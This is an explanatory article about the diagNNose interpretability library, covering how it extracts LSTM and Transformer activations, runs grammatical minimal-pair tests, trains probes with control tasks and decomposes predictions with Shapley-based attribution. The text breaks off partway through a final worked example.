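# diagNNose: a Python library for probing and explaining neural language models

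## What diagNNose is and how an experiment runs in it

diagNNose is an open-source Python library for analysing the internal activations of neural networks, mainly networks that process language. Jaap Jumelet of the University of Amsterdam presented it in November 2020 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural language models. Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, gives its main focus as techniques that help uncover the linguistic knowledge in a model's representations. A typical question is whether a model that writes "the athletes approve" stores somewhere the fact that the subject is plural, and if so in which part of the network.

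In 2020, Hugging Face's transformers library already gave easy access to trained models, Captum computed feature attributions, and LIT displayed model behaviour on screen. Jumelet wanted diagNNose to bring together several interpretability techniques that these packages lacked. It records activations, trains small classifiers on them, tests models on grammatical sentence pairs, and splits a prediction into contributions from the input words. Recording comes first because the classifiers are trained on the activations.

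### Language models and their activations

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. Some models predict the next word from the words before it, while others, such as BERT, predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a piece of one. The network looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers that compute further vectors. An activation is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer (or one gate, explained below). Activations change with every sentence, whereas the network's weights stay the same after training.

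The model uses the last activation to compute one score, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A model that has learned agreement should give "approve" a higher logit than "approves" after "The athletes beside the table".

The library handles two architectures. The older one, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a sentence token by token and carries two vectors along: a cell state *c*, which serves as memory, and a hidden state *h*, which goes to the next layer and the next time step. Three gates control the memory. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, write the forget gate at step *t* as

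$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

Here *x* is the current input, *W* and *V* are weight matrices, *b* is a constant vector (the intercept), and σ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. The input gate *i* and the output gate *o* have the same form with their own weights. So does the candidate memory *c̃*, except that it uses the function tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The two states then follow:

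$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. A forget value near 1 keeps an entry of the old memory, and a value near 0 erases it. If one entry of the cell state records that the subject was plural, the forget gate has to stay near 1 for that entry while the model processes "beside the table". A linguist may therefore want to see the gates as well as the states.

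The Transformer, a newer architecture than the LSTM, processes the tokens of a text together. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw information from the others. The Transformer carries no memory from word to word, has no LSTM gates, and needs no starting state.

### From the alpha to version 1.1

diagNNose initially focused on LSTMs. The package page for the first alpha, 0.1a0, describes it as a set of modules for analysing recurrent neural networks, the family that includes LSTMs. The page lists activation extraction, diagnostic classifiers, intervention studies, analysis of word embeddings, and plots of how a model's state moves through a sentence. The release notes, reproduced by Safety CLI, also list model decompositions and linguistic tasks. Users had to clone the code from GitHub.

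Researchers were already using this early code in 2019, when Jumelet and colleagues put all the code for their new attribution method into the library. They credited the library to Jumelet and Dieuwke Hupkes. The 2020 workshop proceedings list Jumelet as the only author, and the acknowledgements thank Hupkes for feedback. Ecosyste.ms' *diagnnose*, a page of package statistics, lists 758 commits by eight people. Its score for how widely the commits are spread is 0.066, which means that one person made about 93% of them.

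Version 1.0 came out with the workshop presentation and extended the tools to Transformers. Intervention studies no longer appear among the library's features, either in the list Jumelet gave in 2020 or in the one on the package page of diagNNose 1.1. In such a study, a researcher changes an activation while the model runs and observes the effect on the output, which is the direct way to learn whether the model uses the information in the activation.

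Version 1.1 followed on 20 March 2021. According to i-machine-think (2021), the GitHub organisation that hosts the code, it improved support for Transformers and graphics processors, retrieved stored activations faster, and was compatible with version 4.0 of the transformers library.

Jumelet released the library under the MIT License and invited others to contribute. Ecosyste.ms lists the package under Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the code, so the mismatch matters little for research, though anyone redistributing it should check the licence file.

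### One run, from configuration to stored activations

An experiment starts from a configuration file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The file groups settings by what they control, such as the model, the corpus or the extraction. A researcher can override any value from the command line with a flag such as `--model.state_dict`. At the start of each run, diagNNose prints the date and the complete settings, which leaves a record of what produced the results.

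The second step loads the model. Every model class inherits from the abstract class `LanguageModel`, whose methods are listed in diagNNose's *models* documentation. These methods give the names and sizes of the model's activations, turn tokens into embeddings and perform a forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers). An activation's name is a pair, such as `(1, "hx")` for the hidden state of the second layer, since layers are counted from 0. Because the rest of the library relies only on these methods, the same analysis script can run on an LSTM and on a Transformer. Jumelet's case study compared three Transformers with one LSTM in this way.

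The two kinds of model work differently behind the shared interface. For an LSTM, diagNNose reads the trained weights from a file saved with PyTorch, the framework it builds on, and computes the activations itself. PyTorch's own LSTM routine returns the hidden states and the final cell state, but not the gates. The recurrent class in diagNNose instead multiplies the input and the previous hidden state by the weights, splits the result into four parts, applies σ or tanh to each, and stores each part under its own name. This gives six activations per layer: the hidden state, the cell state, the three gates and the candidate memory. With the word embedding added, a two-layer LSTM yields 13 vectors per token. The drawback is that diagNNose loops over the words of the sentence in Python instead of using PyTorch's optimised routine.

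For a Transformer, the library wraps a model from Hugging Face. In the published source, this wrapper returns only one activation per token, either the top layer's hidden state or the output scores. Jumelet's statement that extraction is not restricted to a model's top layer therefore holds for LSTMs but not for Transformers. A user would have to extend the wrapper to find the layer of BERT at which a property first appears.

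Unlike a Transformer, an LSTM needs an initial state before it can process the first word, and the researcher must supply it. Jumelet and colleagues got better results with a state taken from the model itself than with vectors of zeros. They first fed the model a short phrase, a full stop followed by the end-of-sentence token, and started from the resulting state, an effect they describe as a clean slate. This likely helps because a model trained on running text has nearly always processed a new sentence just after the end of another, and has hardly ever started from zeros. The `set_init_states` method in diagNNose computes this state by running the library's own extraction on the phrase and keeping the last token's vectors. The researcher has to request this, because the method uses zeros by default.

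The experiment next needs a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a corpus. For a Hugging Face model, the library picks the matching tokenizer automatically if the configuration gives the model's name under `transformer_type`. The example in the 2020 paper uses `model_name` instead, so a configuration copied from the paper does not trigger the automatic choice in the later code. The corpus is a text file with one sentence per line, followed by any other tab-separated columns the researcher wants, such as the subject's grammatical number or the position of the verb. diagNNose's corpus class tokenizes the sentence column, keeps the other columns with each sentence, and gives every sentence an index.

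The `Extractor` then runs the model on the corpus and collects activations. It first goes through the corpus once and applies a selection function to every token, which returns true if the researcher wants that token's activations. It uses the results to count the vectors each sentence will contribute, and skips sentences that contribute none. It feeds the remaining sentences to the model in batches and picks out the selected vectors. If the researcher has named a directory, it appends each batch to files on disk, one file per activation name, so the collected activations of a large corpus never have to fit in memory together. Jumelet developed the library with limited computing resources and optimised it for small consumer machines, which is clearest in this part of the design.

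The last object in the chain is the `ActivationReader`. Indexing it with `[0, (1, "hx")]` returns the second layer's hidden states for the first sentence, and `[:10]` returns the activations for the first ten sentences when the files hold only one kind of activation. By default, the reader keeps only one kind in memory and drops it when the researcher requests another.

A researcher needs to extract and store the activations only once per model and corpus. A trained model's weights are fixed, so the same sentence always produces the same activations, and the researcher can retrain a classifier on the stored files each time its settings change. Jumelet presents this reuse as the main benefit of the modular design. It does not extend to feature attribution, which needs a new forward pass to track the words' contributions.

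### A worked example: keeping only the verb

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences like "The athletes beside the table approve" and cares only about what the model holds at the verb. Each line of the corpus file carries the sentence, a tab and the verb's position, which is 5 in this case because counting starts at 0. The corpus and extraction groups of the configuration could look like this:

```json
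"corpus": {
  "path": "sentences.tsv",
  "header": ["sen", "extraction_idx"],
  "convert_numerical": true
},
"extract": {
  "activations_dir": "verb_activations",
  "batch_size": 50
}
```

The selection function, which follows the example on the package page of diagNNose, takes two lines:

```python
def selection_func(w_idx, item):
    return w_idx == item.extraction_idx
```

For each token, `w_idx` is its position and `item` is the line of the corpus it comes from. The researcher passes the function to the `Extractor` and calls `extract()`. For simpler cases, diagNNose has ready-made functions that select tokens such as the final token, the *n*th token or the masked token. Three more functions combine selections with "and", "or" and "not".

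Without `convert_numerical`, the corpus class reads the position as the text "5", which never equals the number 5, so the function selects nothing. The position must also be a token index, not a word index. A BERT tokenizer puts a special token before the first word and may split a rare word in two, and either shifts the verb to the right.

An LSTM's activation at position 5 already reflects the verb, whose form shows whether it is singular or plural. To study what information the model had when predicting the verb, the researcher should store the activation at position 4.

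The LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied has two layers of 650 units. If the embeddings also have 650 entries and each number takes up 4 bytes, one token takes up 13 × 650 × 4 = 33,800 bytes. Assuming 10 tokens per sentence, each sentence takes up 338,000 bytes.

| What the researcher keeps | Vectors | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 activations of every token | 130,000 | 338 MB |
| All 13 activations at the verb | 13,000 | 33.8 MB |
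| Top-layer hidden state at the verb | 1,000 | 2.6 MB |

The selection function reduces storage by a factor equal to the sentence length, here 10, and naming a single activation in the configuration reduces it by another factor of 13. For 1,000 sentences, any laptop could store the full set of activations. For 100,000 sentences of 25 tokens, the full set would take 84.5 GB and the top-layer hidden states at the verb 260 MB, so the choice determines whether the experiment fits on an ordinary disk.

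The selection saves little computing time, since an LSTM has to process the whole sentence anyway and the `Extractor` discards the unwanted vectors afterwards. It saves more in an optional mode for models like BERT, in which diagNNose hides one token at a time and runs the model again for each position, because the wrapper skips the positions that the function rejects.

The selection also does not reduce the memory that a single batch needs. The text of diagNNose's *extract* documentation page gives the default batch size as 1, but the code sets it to 1,024 sentences. At 1,024, the whole example corpus forms one batch, and all 338 MB are held in memory before the `Extractor` discards nine-tenths of them. The batch size of 50 in the configuration above reduces this to about 17 MB.

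## Testing grammar and probing activations

A researcher can learn a good deal about a model's grammar from its output alone, before looking at any stored activation. Targeted syntactic evaluation tests whether a model gives a grammatical form a higher probability than a minimally different ungrammatical one. After "The athletes beside the table", for example, the test compares "approve" with "approves". The model passes the item if

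$$P(v_{\text{correct}} \mid \text{context}) > P(v_{\text{wrong}} \mid \text{context})$$

and its accuracy is the share of items it passes. The margin does not count. A model that gives "approve" a probability of 0.003 and "approves" 0.002 passes, although it rates both as unlikely.

For an LSTM, diagNNose feeds in the words before the verb and uses the top layer's hidden state at the last of these words to compute the logits of the two verb forms. It can skip the softmax because softmax never changes the order of two logits from the same context. BERT also reads the words after the verb, so Jumelet replaced the verb with a mask token and compared the two forms at that position.

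Both procedures use one probability per verb form, so each form has to be a single token. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps "confuse" whole but splits "confuses" into "conf" and "uses", and the probability of "conf" covers every word that starts with that token. Jumelet left such verbs out. In the published code, the filter that removes them (`ignore_unk`) is off by default. With the filter off, a form missing from the vocabulary gets the score of the "unknown" token. If both forms are missing, their scores tie and the item counts as an error.

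The 2020 release supported five suites: two collections of agreement sentences (by Linzen and colleagues and by Lakretz and colleagues), Marvin and Linzen's wider range of constructions, a corpus on words like "ever" by Warstadt and colleagues, and a set of pronoun sentences built around gender stereotypes. The latest diagNNose source code adds BLiMP, a broad English benchmark. To add a new test, a researcher needs only a file with a sentence, the right form and the wrong form on each line.

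Some suites compare the probability of one word in two contexts, such as "ever" after "Nobody has" and after "Someone has". This comparison needs the softmax, which divides by a different total in each context. The published code applies the softmax for LSTMs but compares raw logits for Transformers, which can reverse an item's result. Running these suites on BERT therefore requires fixing the code first.

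### The 2020 case study

Jumelet tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilRoBERTa (a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa) and an LSTM on the seven agreement templates of Lakretz and colleagues, with 600 to 900 sentences each. Four of the templates have no noun between subject and verb, as in "The uncle probably avoids", and every model scored at least 98.7% on these. The other three contain an attractor, a noun between subject and verb that may cause the model to get the verb's number wrong.

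| Template and example | Subject, attractor | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamePP: The women near John remember | singular, singular | 93.0 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 99.3 |
| | plural, singular | 88.4 | 65.9 | 32.4 | 68.9 |
| NounPP: The athlete beside the tables approves | singular, singular | 95.7 | 88.9 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| | singular, plural | 93.3 | 84.7 | 91.1 | 87.2 |
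| | plural, singular | 96.7 | 90.6 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| | plural, plural | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| NounPPAdv: The aunt behind the bikes certainly knows | singular, singular | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| | singular, plural | 99.2 | 99.8 | 100 | 91.2 |
| | plural, singular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| | plural, plural | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

DistilRoBERTa scores 32.4% when a name follows a plural subject. This is below the 50% expected by chance, which points to a bias towards the singular verb. The same model scores 85.3% when the singular attractor is an ordinary noun, so it can connect a subject to a verb across a prepositional phrase, but something about names interferes. RoBERTa's problem looks different, because it also fails on 24.3% of the NamePP sentences with a singular subject. Both nouns in those sentences take the same verb form, so copying the number of the nearest noun can't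 explain all its errors.

The 33.5-point gap between RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa is too large to be sampling error, but the 3-point gap between RoBERTa and the LSTM may well be. If the two NamePP conditions are equal in size, each has 300 to 450 sentences, and chance alone moves such a score by four or five points in either direction. The models may also have been tested on slightly different verbs, because each tokenizer splits different words.

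RoBERTa's accuracy for singular subjects and plural attractors rises from 84.7% to 99.8% when an adverb separates the attractor from the verb, so distance doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Perhaps the adverb makes it clearer that a verb must follow. The accuracies can't show whether this is so, and Jumelet used feature attribution to look for the cause of DistilRoBERTa's errors.

### Minimal pairs in 2025 and 2026

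Researchers still test models with such pairs, and *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a better explanation of why the pairing matters. A sentence's probability depends on its meaning and how common its words are, as well as on its grammar, but the meaning hardly changes within a minimal pair. The paper works this out formally and tests it on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Without the pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

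In later work, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a set of 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages. Their program finds a subject and its verb in a grammatically annotated sentence and swaps in a verb form of the wrong number, person or gender. It first checks that the language requires agreement. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb, so a model that favours the singular there is not making a mistake.

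The best of the 42 models that Jumelet and colleagues tested, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, both averaged 90.2%. They scored about 99% on English but 81.1% and 78.3%, respectively, on the least common languages. Attractors that differed in number from the subject still reduced the models' margins, but distance from the subject did not. The models also made more errors when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the wrong one. This problem is related to the one that "confuses" caused in 2020.

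MultiBLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences. diagNNose has an option for this too. Its code scores each token from the activation at that same token, which suits a masked model. But in an LSTM, the activation at a token predicts the next token, so the option gives wrong sentence scores unless the user shifts the positions by one.

Agreement has become an easy test for well-resourced languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP fairly simple because monolingual models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% across European languages. Rarer constructions are somewhat harder. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested words like "ever" in 33 languages. Gemma 3 27B averaged 97.9%, and all twelve multilingual models exceeded 98% on English.

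Güven and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which relies on counts of short word sequences, and it scored 63.2%. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on the rest. A benchmark without such a baseline can therefore make a model's grammar look better than it is. The 2020 attractor sentences partly avoid this problem, because counts of the words that follow "the tables" favour the wrong verb.

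### Diagnostic classifiers

When a language model chooses the correct verb form, its output reflects the subject's number, but this doesn't show where the network represented that number. To find out, researchers use diagnostic classifiers, or probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as grammatical number from a model's activations. If a probe predicts number well from one layer's activations on sentences it has not seen, those activations contain the information in some form.

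The `DCTrainer` class in diagNNose fits a separate probe for each kind of activation the researcher names. For a two-layer LSTM, that allows up to 13 probes. Each probe is linear. From an activation *h* it computes

$$P(\text{label} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where *W* has one row of weights per label. With two labels, this amounts to dividing the space of activations with a flat boundary. A property that is present only in some more tangled form will escape the probe.

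Two optional settings restrict the probe further. A limit on the rank of *W* makes the probe use fewer independent directions in the activation space. This is useful for tasks with many labels, such as parts of speech, but unnecessary for distinguishing singular from plural, where one direction is enough. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a constant, to the training loss. It pushes weights towards zero, so the remaining weights indicate which entries of the activation encode the property. By default, the penalty is off and training makes ten passes over the data.

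After training, the class reports accuracy, F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient and a confusion matrix. The F1 score is redundant because the code uses the "micro" average, which equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label. The Matthews coefficient is useful when one label is much more common than the others. For example, if 90% of the subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" has an accuracy of 0.90 but a coefficient of 0.

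A probe's score depends partly on how the data are divided. The diagNNose data loader accepts a separate test corpus, separate selection functions for training and testing, or a random split. The random split assigns each token separately, so a word such as "athletes" will often appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can then score well by memorising that the word is plural.

A separate test corpus avoids that problem if its words differ from those in the training corpus, but its label numbers may not match. The code numbers the labels separately for each corpus, so if the test corpus lacks one label, the same number can mean "singular" in training and "plural" in testing.

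### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. This control task has no linguistic content, so success on it should come from the probe's own capacity to learn. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

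diagNNose trains the second probe and does the subtraction, but it makes no random labels itself. The code that creates labels in diagNNose calls a function that the researcher supplies, once for every selected token. Without such a function, the trainer reports no selectivity. For a probe of noun number, the function could look like this:

```python
import random
labels = {}

def control_task(w_idx, item):
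    word = item.sen[w_idx]
    return labels.setdefault(word, random.choice(["sg", "pl"]))
```

The dictionary is necessary because diagNNose creates the control labels for the training and test data in separate calls. If the function drew a new label each time, "athletes" could be labelled singular in training and plural in testing, and what a probe learned from the training labels would not help it predict the test labels.

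Suppose the real probe reaches an accuracy of 0.95 and the control probe 0.70, giving a selectivity of 0.25. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 0.50, so the control probe gained 20 points by memorising words. If the researcher had forgotten the dictionary, the control accuracy would have dropped to about 0.50 and selectivity would have risen to 0.45, making the result look better than it is. Now suppose a larger probe scores 0.97 on the real task and 0.90 on the control. It is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 0.07, so it provides much less evidence about the model's activations.

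Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech matched the accuracy of small neural networks and were more selective, which supports the use of linear probes in diagNNose. Selectivities from different tasks are hard to compare, though, because the maximum is about 0.50 with two balanced labels and can be much higher with forty.

The reasoning behind control tasks also has a weak point. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. Activations usually identify the word fairly well, and a probe needs only the word to look up its random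 label. High control accuracy may therefore partly reflect the model.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcuts a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which intermediate states of a model's reasoning would help it solve a task. Earlier states help more often, so a probe might learn only a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the relevant layers outperformed this control.

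### Information that the model may not use

Even a selective probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations, and the network's later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such cases in image models that count objects. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing these activations had little effect on the answer. Replacing them in the middle layers did change the answer, although the count was hard to decode there, so a researcher relying on probes would have looked in the wrong layers.

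*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that, in language models, the features a probe relied on most overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the shared features flipped the answers much more often than removing the same number of features used only by the probe.

One reply is to use the probe to change the model's states. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from an LSTM's states. They then paused the LSTM partway through a sentence and shifted its hidden state and memory slightly, so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct number. This improved the model's choice of verb and had little effect on its predictions in general. This is good evidence that the later computation responds to the direction the probe found. Getting such evidence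 requires an intervention, which diagNNose no longer offers. Later tools carry out such interventions by activation patching.

### Monotonicity and words like "ever"

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) did use diagNNose, and they tried to link their probes to the model's behaviour without intervening on the model. They studied negative polarity items (NPIs), words such as "any" and "ever" that are acceptable in "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not in "Mary ate any cookies". To a good approximation, NPIs need a downward monotone environment, one where a claim about a general term implies the same claim about a narrower one. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", but "Mary ate cookies" doesn't imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies". They asked whether language models learn this category of environment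 and use it to predict NPIs.

The authors trained 37 LSTMs and released them with their code in the repository *monotonicity npi lm*. They trained five on the full corpus of 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text and another five on a version without any sentence that contained one of 40 NPIs. For each of nine types of environment, they trained three more on a version that lacked only the sentences with an NPI in that environment. The version for the type of environment that "rarely" creates, for instance, could include "Mary rarely ate cookies" but not "Mary rarely ate any cookies".

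The authors used diagNNose to train linear probes to distinguish downward monotone environments from their upward monotone counterparts, based on the hidden state just before the negative polarity item. A probe trained on all nine types of environment reached 97% accuracy. To rule out that it had merely memorised words like "rarely", they also trained probes on eight types and tested them on the ninth.

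They then ranked words by how closely the model's output weights matched the probe. An LSTM computes each word's logit by multiplying the hidden state by that word's weight vector and adding a constant. The probe's weights form a vector of the same length. To rank the words, they measured the angle between this vector and that of each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary. They then took the median rank of 11 NPIs. If the probe's weights were unrelated to the model's output weights, the median would be around 25,000. The lowest possible value is about 6, and the probe trained on all environments gave a median of 9.

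The probe accuracies in the table come from testing each probe on the type left out of its training. The ranks come from probes trained only on that type. NPI accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the NPI was more probable in the downward monotone sentence.

| Environment | Probe: full corpus / no NPIs | NPI accuracy: full corpus / no NPIs in this environment | Median NPI rank: full corpus / no NPIs in this environment |
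|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.81 | 14 / 35 |
| Conditionals ("if") | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.65 | 1,121 / 6,634 |
| "No" before a noun | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 16 / 622 |
| "Not" | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 28 / 1,152 |
| "Only" | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 449 / 1,418 |
| Quantifiers ("every") | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 206 / 1,509 |
| Embedded questions | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 82 / 297 |
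| Simple questions | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 14,124 / 28,670 |
| Superlatives | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 1,248 / 3,288 |

Models trained without any NPIs still separated most of the environments, so they must have learned the distinction from other evidence. Superlatives were the exception, with an accuracy of 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. Models also generalized what they had learned about NPIs to environments where their training data had none. Accuracy fell by 15 points for conditionals and 13 for "not", which is more than the slight loss Jumelet and colleagues describe. For simple questions, the already weak link between probe and model fell to chance.

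The ranking partly answers the objection that a model may not use what a probe finds. The hidden state feeds directly into the logits, so moving it along a direction that matches an NPI's weight vector raises that NPI's logit. The comparison works only at the top layer, because earlier activations have no output weights to compare with the probe. A rank also doesn't show how close the match is, since a word can rank ninth out of 50,000 with a fairly modest similarity.

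The diagNNose paper left control tasks to later work, although the library already supported them. Testing on an unseen type of environment is arguably a stricter check here, since memorising "rarely" doesn't help with "only". The probes don't show whether the models learned which inferences an environment allows or some other property that these environments happen to share.

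## Splitting a prediction into contributions from each word

A probe can find the subject's number in an activation, but its accuracy doesn't show which words led the model to favour a particular verb. Feature attribution addresses this by dividing the model's output into contributions from the parts of its input. If the logit of "approve" is 9, for example, an attribution might assign 6 to "athletes", −2 to "table" and 5 to everything else, including the model's intercepts.

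These contributions add up to the logit. Jumelet calls this property efficiency and thinks it ensures a certain degree of faithfulness to the model. Efficiency would be easy to achieve if the network added up one effect per word. In an LSTM or a Transformer, the effect of one word depends on the others, so every attribution method needs a rule for dividing joint effects among the words.

### Shapley values

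One such rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the words and the gain is the model's output. Let *N* be the set of all *n* words, and let *v(S)* be the output when only the words in *S* are present. The Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

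The bracketed term is the change in the output when word *i* is added to the words in *S*. The fraction is the share of all word orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding *i*, taken over all orders. For example, if the output is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, whichever word comes second adds 1. Each word comes second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

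Shapley values always sum to the full output minus the output with no words. They take a lot of computation, though, because the number of word sets doubles with every extra word. The researcher must also decide what it means for a word to be absent, since a network's input can't contain a gap.

### Contextual Decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, found a cheaper way for LSTMs, called Contextual Decomposition (CD). It runs the network on the complete sentence and keeps two accounts along the way. The researcher chooses a phrase, such as "the athletes", and CD splits every hidden state and every cell state into a part β that comes from the phrase and a part γ that involves anything else:

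$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad\qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The logits are *Dh + b*, where *D* holds the output weights and *b* is the output layer's bias, so the phrase contributes *Dβ* to the logits at the last step.

The gates make this split difficult, because σ and tanh of a sum are not the sums of their separate values. CD therefore replaces each of these functions with a sum of contributions from its inputs, which Jumelet and colleagues call a factorised activation function. For two inputs, the contribution of the first is

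$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

This is the Shapley value of *y₁* within that single function. A gate has at most four inputs here, so there are few orders to average over.

Each gate now consists of a β part, a γ part and an intercept, so CD can multiply out the LSTM's memory update. Multiplying the forget gate's three parts by the old memory's two gives six products, and multiplying the input gate's three parts by the candidate memory's three gives nine more. Five of these 15 products combine β with β or β with an intercept, and CD assigns them to the phrase. It assigns the other ten to γ.

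Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on sentiment analysis. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas four other methods did not score "favorite" as positive. On a set of movie reviews, CD's word scores correlated at 0.76 with the coefficients of a logistic regression, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the rest. On Yelp reviews, CD's correlation was 0.52, within the other methods' range of 0.34 to 0.56. These comparisons show that CD's scores are sensible, but the logistic regression may use words differently from the LSTM.

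### What GCD changes

In "The athletes beside the table approve", the verb's form depends on "athletes", but the words in between affect the gates that preserve this information and release it at the right time. CD puts the product of the phrase's information and a gate set by other words into γ, so the phrase's measured contribution omits information that came from it. Generalised Contextual Decomposition (GCD), by Jumelet and colleagues, lets the researcher choose which interactions count towards the phrase.

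The table shows all 15 cross-terms. "CD" marks the five that both methods assign to the phrase, and "GCD" marks those that Jumelet and colleagues added in their main setting.

| Part of the gate | Old memory: β | Old memory: γ | Candidate: β | Candidate: γ | Candidate: intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | CD | – | CD | – | CD |
| γ | GCD | – | GCD | – | – |
| Intercept | CD | – | CD | – | GCD, while reading the phrase |

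The rule counts information from the phrase as the phrase's contribution even when other words control the gate it passes through, but it doesn't count outside information that passes through a gate the phrase controls. Other settings let the researcher track only the intercepts, or exclude every interaction with an intercept.

GCD also changes how activation functions are factorised. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the intercept first in the order. Its contribution then doesn't depend on the other inputs, which makes it larger. For example, if tanh receives 2 from a phrase and 1 from an intercept, its output is 0.995. With the intercept first, the intercept gets tanh(1) = 0.76 and the phrase gets the remaining 0.23. Averaged over both orders, the intercept gets 0.40 and the phrase 0.60. Jumelet and colleagues use all orders. They noticed the effect of this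 choice only after reviewers had read their paper. They then recalculated their results, which changed the numbers but not the conclusions.

### How diagNNose decomposes any model

The equations above apply only to LSTMs, and earlier implementations of CD depended on a fixed model structure. Jumelet presents the version in diagNNose as the first that works for any architecture. It follows each operation a model performs, such as matrix multiplication or tanh, instead of the equations of one kind of network.

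The central class, described in diagNNose's *attribute* documentation, is `ShapleyTensor`. It holds an ordinary PyTorch vector or matrix together with a list of contributions that sum to it. PyTorch has a hook called `__torch_function__`, which lets an object take over any operation applied to it. When a model operates on a `ShapleyTensor`, diagNNose first computes the normal result, then works out the new contributions, and passes both on in a new `ShapleyTensor`. The model's own code stays the same. The contributions change according to the operation:

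| Operation | New contributions |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by a weight matrix | diagNNose multiplies each contribution separately |
| Adding two decomposed vectors | It adds the matching contributions |
| Adding an intercept or another ordinary vector | The whole vector goes to the baseline partition |
| Other calculations, such as tanh, and products of two decomposed vectors | It computes Shapley values for this one operation |

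Linear operations don't require Shapley values because *W*(β + γ) = *W*β + *W*γ. The baseline partition collects contributions that don't come from any particular word. It also includes an operation's output when its input is zero, such as σ(0) = 0.5. A BERT-like model adds each token's position embedding as an ordinary vector, so this word-order information also counts as baseline.

In the Shapley step, diagNNose treats a word as absent by leaving its contribution out of the sum that enters the operation. It either goes through every set of contributions or samples random orders. Each sampled order starts from nothing and ends with the complete input, so even one sample gives contributions that sum to the right total. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that a researcher has drawn enough samples.

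### Why a correct sum doesn't settle the attribution

A small calculation shows a more basic limit. A function adds two inputs, applies ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0), and squares the result. For *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, the output is 1.

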